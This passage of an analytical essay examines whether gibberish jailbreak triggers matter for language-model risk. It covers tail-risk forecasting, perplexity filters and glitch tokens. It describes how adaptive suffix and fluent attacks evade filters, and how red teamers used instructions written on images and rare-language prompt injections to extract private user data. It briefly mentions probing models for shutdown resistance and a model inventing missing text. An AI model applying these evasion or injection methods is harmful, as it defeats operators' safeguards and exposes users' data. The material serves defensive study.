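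| Requests | Expected failures at p = 10⁻⁶ | Chance of at least one | Expected failures at p = 10⁻⁹ | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1 | 63% |
| 365 billion | 365,000 | almost 100% | 365 | almost 100% |

The last row covers a year of traffic at a billion requests a day. This volume is realistic, since people send language models billions of queries daily (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

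Suppose that gibberish triggers together make up one input in a billion and always cause a failure. A system that receives a billion inputs a year will fail on gibberish about once a year, and one that receives a billion a day will fail on it about once a day. One failure a day is probably negligible if the system writes a rude poem, but not if it wires money to a stranger.

But scale multiplies the other failures by the same factor. If fluent prompts cause one failure in every 100,000 inputs, the larger system will have 10,000 of those failures a day and one from gibberish. Gibberish causes about one in 10,000 of the failures at either size. Larger deployments are therefore a reason to care about smaller probabilities, but not about gibberish in particular.

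### Expected harm and a never-once standard

R measures expected harm. For some failures, people instead require that they never happen. Jones and colleagues have this standard in mind when they write that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic", and they want to know the probability of at least one failure among n requests.

The two standards give nearly the same result when n · p, the expected number of failures, is small, because the probability of at least one failure is then about n · p. They differ more as n · p grows, because the expected number keeps rising while the probability cannot exceed 1.

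In the example above, a developer who removed every gibberish failure would cut the expected number of failures by a hundredth of a percent. The model would still not meet a never-once standard, because fluent prompts would cause a failure within seconds. But if the developer had somehow fixed all the fluent failures, a gibberish failure would still be almost certain within a week. Gibberish failures therefore determine whether the model meets a never-once standard only after the developer has fixed the more common failures.

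Nobody can meet the standard literally, because a language model gives every token some probability. Unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens, any reply can follow any input. A usable version needs a limit, such as a 1% chance of even one failure over the system's life. If the system will handle a trillion inputs, that limit allows a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ per input. Failure-triggering gibberish that made up one input in a billion would exceed this by a factor of 100,000.

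Premise 1 can account for most of this, because a catastrophe has an enormous h(x) and so already counts heavily in expected harm. But the formula for R is wrong when failures aren't separate events. It treats the thousandth leak of a secret as being as harmful as the first, although the first did nearly all the damage. For such failures, expected harm is roughly the harm of one failure times the probability of at least one. If fluent prompts are almost certain to leak the secret anyway, gibberish adds even less to expected harm than its share of the failures would suggest.

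### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Direct testing on plausible inputs cannot detect failures much rarer than about one in a few hundred thousand. Jones and colleagues try to estimate the risk of rarer failures by using information that ordinary testing discards. Two queries that the model has refused a hundred times each may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. Ordinary testing records no failures for either query, even though the first is much more likely to produce one.

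They define three measures of risk over n deployment queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − e(x₁)) · (1 − e(x₂)) · … · (1 − e(xₙ)).

Two hypothetical systems that each receive a million queries show how far these can differ. In system A, every query has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting the failure. In system B, one query elicits it 90% of the time and the rest never do.

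| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 0.5) | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |
| Expected failures | 1 | 0.9 |

System B's one bad query behaves like a gibberish trigger. B has slightly fewer expected failures than A, but its worst-query risk is 900,000 times higher. A trigger will therefore look far more alarming to someone who reports worst-query risk than to someone who reports R.

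To forecast the worst-query risk of a large deployment from a small test, Jones and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They measure the elicitation probability e of each of m test queries.
2. They convert each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), which rises as e rises.
3. They keep the ten highest scores and pair each with the share S of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, the top score goes with a share of about 1/1,000 and the tenth with about 10/1,000.
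4. They fit a straight line through the ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
5. They extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability, e = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events like floods and record temperatures. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many draws follows one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S is close to a straight line far out in the tail.

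The line implies that the exponent of the elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the tenth-best of 1,000 test queries works once in 10⁹ tries and the best works once in 10⁶. The exponent falls from 9 to 6, so the factor is two thirds. At that rate, the best of 10,000 queries should work once in 10⁴ tries, the best of 100,000 about once in 460, and the best of a million about once in 60, which lets the developer forecast a usable jailbreak without having seen one succeed.

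For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers gave these queries to two Claude models and to their base models (the versions before safety training). They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model.

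Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 test queries, fell within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, which ranged from 100 to 1,000 test queries and from 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About 34% of the forecasts were underestimates, the dangerous kind of error because they give a developer false confidence. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated 72% of the time.

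The researchers also tried inputs that were not designed to cause trouble. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that businesses give a model, for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers gave each prompt to a model and asked whether it would, for example, resist being switched off. The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was only 0.06 orders of magnitude. But the questions had two possible answers, so the probabilities were often large to begin with, which left less room for error.

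These are good results for a method that uses ten data points, but they cover only tens of thousands of queries. Nobody has checked the forecasts at a billion queries, because generating the true answer would take too much compute. Parulekar and Liu suggest that methods like theirs could make such forecasts more precise by better estimating individual elicitation probabilities.

Jones and colleagues also discuss searching for failures with an optimiser, as the suffix attacks do, instead of forecasting them. Such a search can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice", and it can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. They would balance the two approaches, since each rests on its own assumptions about what generalises.

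### Gibberish in and out of the evaluation set

The forecast assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the main experiments, both came from the same pool of 100,000, so the accuracy figures don't test this assumption. With gibberish, the assumption can fail, and the forecast can then be too high or too low.

Suppose a team builds a test set from 990 ordinary queries and ten gibberish triggers that each work 90% of the time. The triggers get the ten highest scores, and the line is fitted to those scores alone. The team learns nothing about the ordinary queries, which affect the line only through their number. It forecasts that about one deployment input in 100 will fail nine times out of ten, or nine million failures in a billion inputs. If triggers really make up one input in a billion, they will cause about one failure, so the team has overestimated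 their effect ten-million-fold.

In an extreme version, the test distribution consists entirely of machine-composed strings. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues generate prompts by picking random points in the space a language model uses to represent tokens, then taking the nearest token to each point. This gives them an exact distribution over prompts, and with as few as 200 tests they can estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply. All twelve models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced such replies. The probabilities changed substantially when they generated the prompts with a different model. They warn that these figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

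Leaving gibberish out can make forecasts of deployment risk too low. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave a small model a password to keep secret and tried to extract it with adversarial prompts. Nearly all the prompts were readable and built from jailbreak templates, but 0.32% carried optimised gibberish suffixes of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced. Schwarzer and Niekum then used 44 prompts to forecast the worst result among 891 others. About 87% of test sets that size contain no gibberish suffix, while the deployment set nearly always contains at least one.

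The forecast failed in this experiment, which was designed to make it fail. For one password, in a version with stricter instructions to the model, the typical error over 200 random divisions of the prompts was 5.3 orders of magnitude. In one unusually bad division, the forecast of the highest leak probability was 10.1 orders of magnitude too low.

Both sets of prompts came from the same pool, so the assumption of a shared distribution held. The trouble was that 44 prompts can't represent something that makes up 0.32% of the pool. If a kind of input has share g, the probability that m test inputs include none of it while n deployment inputs include at least one is

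(1 − g)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − g)ⁿ].

If one query in a million is of a certain kind, there is a 99.9% chance that a random test of 1,000 queries will include none of that kind and a deployment of a billion queries will include at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard overall measures while the worst of N inputs differs between them by any amount, provided N is large enough. Their proof adds a high-risk kind of input that makes up 2/N of the distribution. When N is a billion, that share is two in a billion, which no comparison of ordinary traffic would detect. A better simulation of users may therefore not solve the problem, because it could reproduce what people send almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the worst query.

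It would not be badly wrong about the overall failure rate, to which an extra two inputs in a billion can add at most two failures in a billion. This suggests keeping the two kinds of input apart and combining them only at the end:

P(failure) = (1 − g) · F(ordinary) + g · F(gibberish),

where g is now the share of deployment inputs that contain gibberish and each F is the failure rate within its group. F(gibberish) can't exceed 1, so the second term can't exceed g, however many triggers a red team collects. Its 350 gibberish failures may show that some strings work very reliably, but the size of the term depends mainly on how often anybody will send one.

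Forecasts of ordinary failures can also be inaccurate for rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low on average for all eleven models they tested. But in a separate analysis of one of those models, with a similar set of prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

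### Plain requests that fail once in ten thousand tries

Experiments can help determine how much of the tail lies in ordinary language. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five openly available chat models, without using jailbreaks. One request asked for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details.

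They first took each model's "greedy" reply, which it builds by always choosing the most likely next token. They then drew 10,000 random replies to each request and counted the requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Harmful greedy reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
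| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who sent each request once and took the greedy reply would have called the last four models safe. Repetition also changed the ranking, since the larger Llama model failed on fewer requests than Qwen up to about 1,000 replies per request and on more beyond that.

Another language model judged the 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would record at least one false failure on 63% of requests. It flagged Olmo's replies on only 17.9% of requests, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, its false alarm rate on those replies was at most about two in 100,000. The rate may have been higher on other models' replies.

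Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over outputs, with an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal distribution. To make the model refuse less, they find the direction in which its average internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and partly remove that direction while the model writes. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

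If the unsafe model differs too much from the original, it produces replies the original would hardly ever write, and the weights become erratic. So they blend its token probabilities with the original's, then switch to the original alone after a certain number of tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point. The estimates match those from plain sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer replies. An elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁴ takes around 500 replies to estimate, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure.

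Reweighting is easier for replies than for inputs, because both versions of the model assign a probability to any reply. But the method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also test how rewording a request affects the elicitation probability. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request without trying to make them more effective. It refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests. Changing only the wording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase.

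Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, since some estimates will be high by luck. But plain sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the worst paraphrases. The corresponding rates were 11% and 61% for the larger Llama model, and 17% and 64% for Qwen.

Angell and colleagues also used part of the paraphrase data to predict the worst-case risk on the rest, with good results. They divided the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so most of the "unseen" queries closely resembled ones already measured, which made the test easier than it sounds.

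Much of the risk from rare failures therefore doesn't require strange inputs. If one harmful request, in all its common wordings, makes up one input in 100,000 and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, it adds ten times as much to the failure probability as gibberish triggers that always work but make up one input in a billion.

The evidence is strongest for openly harmful requests and for fairly small models. For questions asked without bad intent, Angell and colleagues measured only flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each. They say a realistic model of everyday prompts would be a very valuable extension. OpenAI came closer to everyday use by replaying conversations that had not been selected for difficulty, and found misbehaviour at rates of a few replies in 100,000. At a billion replies a day, each such rate would mean tens of thousands of failures a day.

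## Perplexity and the gibberish that ordinary use produces

Premise 3 is that gibberish triggers have negligible probability. Ordinary use produces plenty of text that reads as nonsense, from error logs to badly scanned letters, and some of it makes models fail. The premise seems more plausible for strings of twenty unrelated word fragments, which nobody types into a chatbot by mistake, but attackers could make it false by sending them on purpose.

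### Calculating perplexity

Researchers usually measure how much a text resembles gibberish by its perplexity. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that a scoring model gives the i-th token after reading the ones before it. This amounts to multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, dividing 1 by the result and taking the t-th root. A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely ones.

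Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.02. Their product is 0.00025, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.00025, or about 8. If the last token instead had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be about 95.

Because perplexity is an average, a long fluent passage can hide a short strange one. A 20-token request with a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 50,000 have a combined perplexity of 1,000. If the request is 180 tokens long instead, the combined perplexity is only about 44.

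The score also depends on which model computes it. Many studies use GPT-2, which is small and was trained mostly on English text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, attributes GPT-2's poorer results on multilingual text to its weaker, less stable probability estimates for other languages.

A language model's probability for a message also differs from the probability that a user will send it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" is about 137. Doubling the final letter raises it to 1,045, though the meaning is unchanged and people often make such typos. A red team that took the probabilities p(x) for importance sampling from an off-the-shelf language model would therefore tend to give accidental nonsense too little weight. A model trained on real user messages should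 do better.

### From single strings to sets

Inverting the formula gives a text of t tokens a probability of PPL(x)⁻ᵗ under the scoring model, so a fluent 30-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of 20⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. Any one of the 10⁹⁴ random 20-token strings mentioned earlier has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴.

The second number is 10⁵⁵ times smaller, but this makes no practical difference, because neither string would be likely to appear by chance even if a system handled a billion inputs a day until the sun burned out. If a string's improbability were a reason to ignore the failure it triggers, a red team could also ignore failures triggered by nearly every fluent prompt.

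Fluent prompts matter because there are so many of them. If typical 30-token prompts have a perplexity of about 20, there are roughly 10³⁹ of them, and their probabilities add up to something close to 1. The useful quantity is therefore the total probability of the set S of all inputs that trigger the same failure:

P(S) = Σ p(x), summed over every x in S.

Nobody can list S, but for any one kind of gibberish the sum reduces to a product of two numbers,

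P(S) = k · s,

where k is the share of deployment inputs that are gibberish of that kind and s is the share of those inputs that trigger the failure. The number of possible strings drops out.

Suppose that one message in 10,000 comes from somebody mashing the keyboard, and that one in a million of those messages triggers a certain failure. The probability of the failure from this cause is 10⁻¹⁰ per input. A system that receives a billion inputs a day would fail this way about once every ten days, even though each particular string would probably never appear again.

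For adversarial suffixes, s is probably tiny. *AmpleGCG* (2024) describes a model trained to produce suffixes in bulk, so there are certainly many that work, but researchers find them by guided search or by training a generator on the results of such searches. Random nonsense rarely works, though how rarely is unknown. Honest users also make few harmful requests, so they are unlikely to attach a suffix to one. Premise 3 therefore seems safe for adversarial suffixes and honest users. It needs separate checking for kinds of gibberish with a larger k, such as pasted logs, or a larger s, such as strings that a model has barely learned to process.

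### Perplexity filters

Developers can also reduce the effect of gibberish with a perplexity filter, which rejects any input whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Two groups proposed such filters within weeks of the publication of the suffix attacks in 2023.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with the published attack code and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, which was about the best single threshold for telling attacks from harmless prompts. But some of the roughly 175,000 harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. The high-scoring harmless prompts were mainly single words and short phrases, particularly those with code, mathematics, foreign words, misspellings or odd symbols.

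Attack prompts are long because each consists of a whole request plus a suffix. A classifier that used length as well as perplexity caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold for their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a standard benchmark. They also tried a windowed filter, which scores each stretch of ten tokens separately so that fluent text around a strange suffix can't lower its score. Both filters caught practically every suffix attack on all five models in the study.

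They then ran the filters on ordinary instructions. The plain filter flagged 6% of them on average and the windowed filter flagged 9%, a rate they called "untenable" for a filter that discards what it flags. They suggested checking suspicious inputs further instead. When they changed the attack to favour low perplexity, it struggled to find strings that were fluent enough to pass the filter but still strange enough to work as attacks. They wondered whether better search methods could find them.

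By 2025 some had. Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, wanted a standard limit on how strange an attack may look, so that researchers could compare attacks on equal terms. Neural scoring models don't give comparable perplexities, so they used a much simpler one based on counts of pairs of adjacent tokens in a large body of text. Roughly,

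p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) = count(xᵢ₋₁ followed by xᵢ) / count(xᵢ₋₁).

Their filter slides an eight-token window along the input, computes the perplexity inside each window and rejects the input if any window exceeds 38,276. They chose this threshold so that 99.9% of benign text would pass. It is high because the model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it often assigns a low probability to the actual token, and because even the least predictable eight tokens in almost every benign text have to pass.

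The success rate of gibberish attacks designed without the filter in mind fell to about zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to search only among strings the filter would accept. The best of these succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without the filter. A stricter threshold would stop more attacks but also block more honest users.

### Fluent attacks and low-perplexity nonsense

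Other attacks pass a perplexity filter because they are readable. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities between 5.6 and 320 for the plain requests in a standard benchmark. Prompts from one fluent automated attack scored between 12 and 270, while most of those from a gibberish attack scored above 6,000. Any threshold between 320 and 6,000 would block most of the gibberish prompts and none of the fluent ones.

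*LatentBreak* (2025) finds the same split with a windowed filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. Suffix attacks dropped to near-zero success, but an attack that swaps ordinary words for other ordinary words kept much of its success rate. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), removing the 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity left 213 prompts from a gibberish attack and at least 1,038 from each of three fluent ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. The researchers don't consider the detector badly designed, since it works on the attacks it was built for.

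Perplexity can also fail to identify nonsense. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes suffixes that mean nothing to a reader but consist largely of formatting marks, which lowers their perplexity. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) finds that some suffixes that take little compute to find fall in the same perplexity range as harmless instructions, but lose this advantage against a filter that judges the model's reply instead. *GhostPrompt* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter flagged almost every prompt with an attack suffix until the researchers lengthened the fluent part, and that the filter raised too many false alarms for practical use.

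So a perplexity filter doesn't separate gibberish from language, let alone attacks from honest requests. A team that sorted its findings by perplexity would count some nonsense as fluent and some honest typing errors as gibberish.

### What a filter does to the estimate

The harm a deployed model does depends on the whole system, which includes the filters around it, its standing instructions and the tools it can use. If a filter blocks input x with probability b(x), and a blocked input causes no failure, the elicitation probability of the system is

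e_system(x) = (1 − b(x)) · e(x).

A red team that attacks the model without its filter measures e(x), which is the wrong quantity if customers will use only the filtered version. If a filter blocks all 350 gibberish inputs that caused failures in a red team's report, those inputs add nothing to that product's risk. They still count, weighted by their probability, for anyone who gets the same model without the filter, perhaps through an API or as downloadable weights.

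Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an idea of b(x) for prompt injections. It describes a filter that scored only the email an outsider could have written, not the rest of the conversation. The filter caught 75% of gibberish injections aimed at one model with no false alarms on a set of harmless emails, and 68% of those aimed at another with 1% false alarms. Scoring windows of 20 tokens raised detection to 81% with no false alarms in the researchers' data. The filter did poorly against readable injections. Google's researchers warn that no single threshold may suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

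In the earlier example, where gibberish causes one failure in a billion inputs, such a filter would barely change the total number of failures. At a billion inputs a day, a filter that passes 99.9% of honest text would block a million honest inputs a day to stop a single gibberish trigger, which might annoy a lot of people. A developer would need a better reason than accidental gibberish to install it, such as a belief that attackers will send many more triggers. Sending flagged inputs to a second check, as Jain and colleagues suggested, would do less harm. The developer would also learn how much of the traffic is strange and what the strange part consists of.

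### Honest text that scores like gibberish

A perplexity filter's false alarms are evidence about premise 3, because each one is a high-perplexity input from an honest source. The false-alarm rate varies greatly with the kind of text.

| Filter | Honest text | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | Ordinary instructions | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, ten-token window | Ordinary instructions | 8.9% |
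| Boreiko and colleagues, eight-token window | English | 0.3% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, eight-token window | Chinese | 0% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, eight-token window | Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, eight-token window | Finnish | 68.7% |

Finnish and Hungarian build long words from many parts. A tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) designed mainly for English probably splits these words into fragments that rarely appear next to each other in the reference text. The result for Chinese suggests that a language's difference from English isn't the whole explanation.

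Even a small language community can cause most of the false alarms, because an ordinary question in Finnish, such as one about train times, gets a more suspicious score than most English inputs. If 1% of users wrote in Finnish and the rest in English, this filter would flag about 0.7% of all inputs because they were Finnish and 0.3% because they were strange English.

Encoded data causes similar trouble. Programs often convert images, keys and other files into long runs of letters and digits to send or store them as text. *SkillGate* (2026) tests a detector of malicious instructions on 1,500 harmless files written for coding agents, which are models that write and run software. The detector wrongly flagged about 17 of them, or 1.1%, mostly because of encoded data in code examples and documentation. The detector looks for suspicious patterns instead of measuring perplexity, so the figure doesn't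 belong in the table, but it does show that harmless files that agents routinely read can contain text that is meaningless to people.

Agents also write text for themselves and each other, including notes saved to long-term memory. *MemPoison* (2026) applies a perplexity filter to such notes and finds that thresholds strict enough to stop its attack noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness. Presumably GPT-2, the scoring model, assigns high perplexity to some legitimate notes. For this kind of text, k may grow as agents exchange more messages that no person reads, because nobody will object if the style becomes strange.

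Scanned documents are probably another source of gibberish in ordinary use. If doubling a single letter can raise a short sentence's perplexity from 137 to 1,045, a scanner that misreads every tenth character will turn a sensible document into gibberish by any of these measures.

High perplexity alone does no harm, however. A model that reads a Finnish question correctly hasn't failed, even if GPT-2 assigns the question high perplexity. These false alarms show that k can be large for benign high-perplexity input, but they don't establish the value of s. Most such inputs presumably get a normal answer.

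### What chat logs can tell

The obvious way to measure k for ordinary users is to look at what they send. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, the best-known public source, by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their conversations. It has about a million conversations, with over 2.5 million exchanges in total.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a classification of 1,000 random WildChat prompts in which 6.7% were related to coding. This gives a rough estimate of how common one source of high-perplexity text is, but a question about coding may contain no code, and other prompts may include pasted tables or logs. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English transcripts out of 1,039,785, so 54% of the conversations were not in English, and a filter tuned on English would be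 tuned on less than half of this traffic.

No one seems to have published the share of WildChat inputs that exceed a given perplexity, or the share that are pasted logs, encoded data, scanning errors or keyboard mashing. Researchers often remove such material before analysis. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* left out conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, generally because the input was invalid, along with those labelled adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. These exclusions are sensible in a study of how conversations go wrong, but they would remove most of the accidental gibberish.

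A count from WildChat would need care. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind but not a representative one, since heavy users dominate it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds huge spikes in a later, larger release, caused by programs sending many prompts built from the same template, so it uses only conversations from before September 2024. A study of human habits should exclude those prompts, but an estimate of deployment risk should include them if programs also use the system, because a program with a faulty template can send the same nonsense thousands of times.

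Alon and Kamfonas noted in 2023 that data reflecting the full range of real use would be ideal for setting a threshold. Three years later, such data still appear to be available only to the companies that run the chatbots.

### Glitch tokens

The clearest examples of gibberish that honest users can come across by accident are glitch tokens, which are vocabulary items that a model hardly saw in training. Developers usually build the vocabulary first, by merging characters and fragments that often occur together in a sample of text. A username or a piece of computer code that is common in that sample can get its own token. If the string is then rare in the text used to train the model, the model learns little about it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this as the cause of glitch tokens, which occur too few times for the model to form a stable internal representation.

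*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in a model's internal representations, which makes them easier to detect. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how an ordinary user can encounter one. When the name of an icon library was typed as a single word, a model described a game about building forts, but it described the library when the name had a space in the middle. Someone looking for icons could easily type either version.

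Tang and colleagues asked ten openly available models to repeat every item in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 12% and 20% of the items, which were classed as glitch tokens. This definition is broad, since language models are known to be bad at counting letters, and between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens caused failures only in counting. The failures also carried over to more useful work. The researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested them in questions about named things, exact copying and the completion of names in code. The models failed at least one of these three tasks on 70.7% of the tokens.

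Tang and colleagues propose a repair that changes neither the model nor the user's text. It replaces each glitch token with a sequence of better-learned tokens that spell the same string. This raised average accuracy on the three tasks from 45% to 68%, which is good evidence that the tokens themselves caused many of the errors. The remaining errors may be due more to the obscurity of the strings. The researchers also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of these requests before the repair and 6.1% after it, although the text of the requests was identical.

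A perplexity filter would seldom catch such a token. If a 100-token message has a perplexity of 20, replacing one token with another that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the scoring model raises the perplexity only to about 24. Even in a ten-token window, it would be about 118, well within the range reported for plain English requests.

How often this happens to real users is unknown. Tang and colleagues measured the effect on running text using passages that another model had written around the tokens, so their results describe s for glitch tokens but not k. Even if each token is rare, the total across all of them could be substantial. One of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, had 29,451 glitch tokens. If each appeared in only one message in 100 million, about three messages in 10,000 would contain one, or nearly 300,000 a day at a billion messages a day. That frequency is invented, but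 anyone with a list of glitch tokens and a chat log could count the real one.

Most of the resulting failures would be minor. A user who asks about icons and gets an answer about forts will rephrase the question. The harm is greater when no one reads the output, for example when an agent miscopies a product code into an order.

### Unfinished messages

Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitch text in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as signs that the problem persists in current models. The Claude case probably has a different cause, and it better illustrates why sets matter. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), a short message that introduces some text but ends without including it could make the model invent the missing text and continue from it, instead of asking what the user meant to send. *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) traces the discovery to Reddit users. The words in the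 message are common, so the failure can be explained without a barely trained token.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 …* (2026), a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports about 1,370 logged calls that explore the same behaviour. The blogger had Claude send the model stray formatting marks, of the sort that start a heading or draw a line across a page. Six different marks triggered the behaviour. When the message contained nothing else, the model often wrote an entire document, such as a short story or a technical specification. Ten identical messages got replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens, so testing an input once would have revealed very little.

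The failure that each of these marks triggers can also be triggered by other marks, half-written document headers and readable messages whose author forgot to paste the attachment. People often forget attachments, so together these inputs could be many times more probable than the particular mark in a red team's report. A red team that found one of these marks might well file it as something no customer would send, because it looks like gibberish.

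The model's standing instructions made a large difference. Without any, the model wrote a document in between 7 and 10 of every 12 tries. With a generic line calling it a helpful assistant, it still did so in 9 of 12. With a line explaining that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in 0 of 24, though a true rate as high as 12% would still be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. Comments under *Opus 5 Glitch Text* fit this pattern. One user failed to reproduce the behaviour in more than 30 tries in Anthropic's chat application but succeeded through the API, and another reported that a message that used to trigger it in the application no longer did.

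Someone who forgets to attach a file in the chat application will therefore most likely get a polite question. Businesses that call the model directly with little or no instruction are more exposed. For example, a script might send the contents of a file to be summarised every night. If the file contains only a dividing line one night, the script could store an invented document as the summary without anybody noticing.

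## Whether attackers use gibberish triggers

An honest user would have to find a gibberish trigger by chance, but an attacker can search for one or copy one somebody else found. Premise 3 therefore needs a separate test against the attacker distribution. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in 1,000 uses a gibberish trigger. Triggers then make up one input in a million, a thousand times the rate of one in a billion assumed in earlier examples. Nobody seems to have published either of these fractions for a commercial chatbot. But companies and researchers have published a good deal about how attackers write, and nearly all the attacks they describe are in plain language.

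### Why attackers can do without gibberish

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. One of its eight lessons is that attackers don't need to compute gradients, as the suffix searches do, to break an AI system. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one operation, the testers wrote harmful instructions on an image. The model usually refused such instructions as text but often complied when they were in the image.

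A gradient search takes a lot of computation and typically needs full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The model is also only one part of a product, and an attacker may find the other parts easier to exploit. In one operation, testers used hand-written prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then made the system write a script that called those functions, ran it and extracted private user data.

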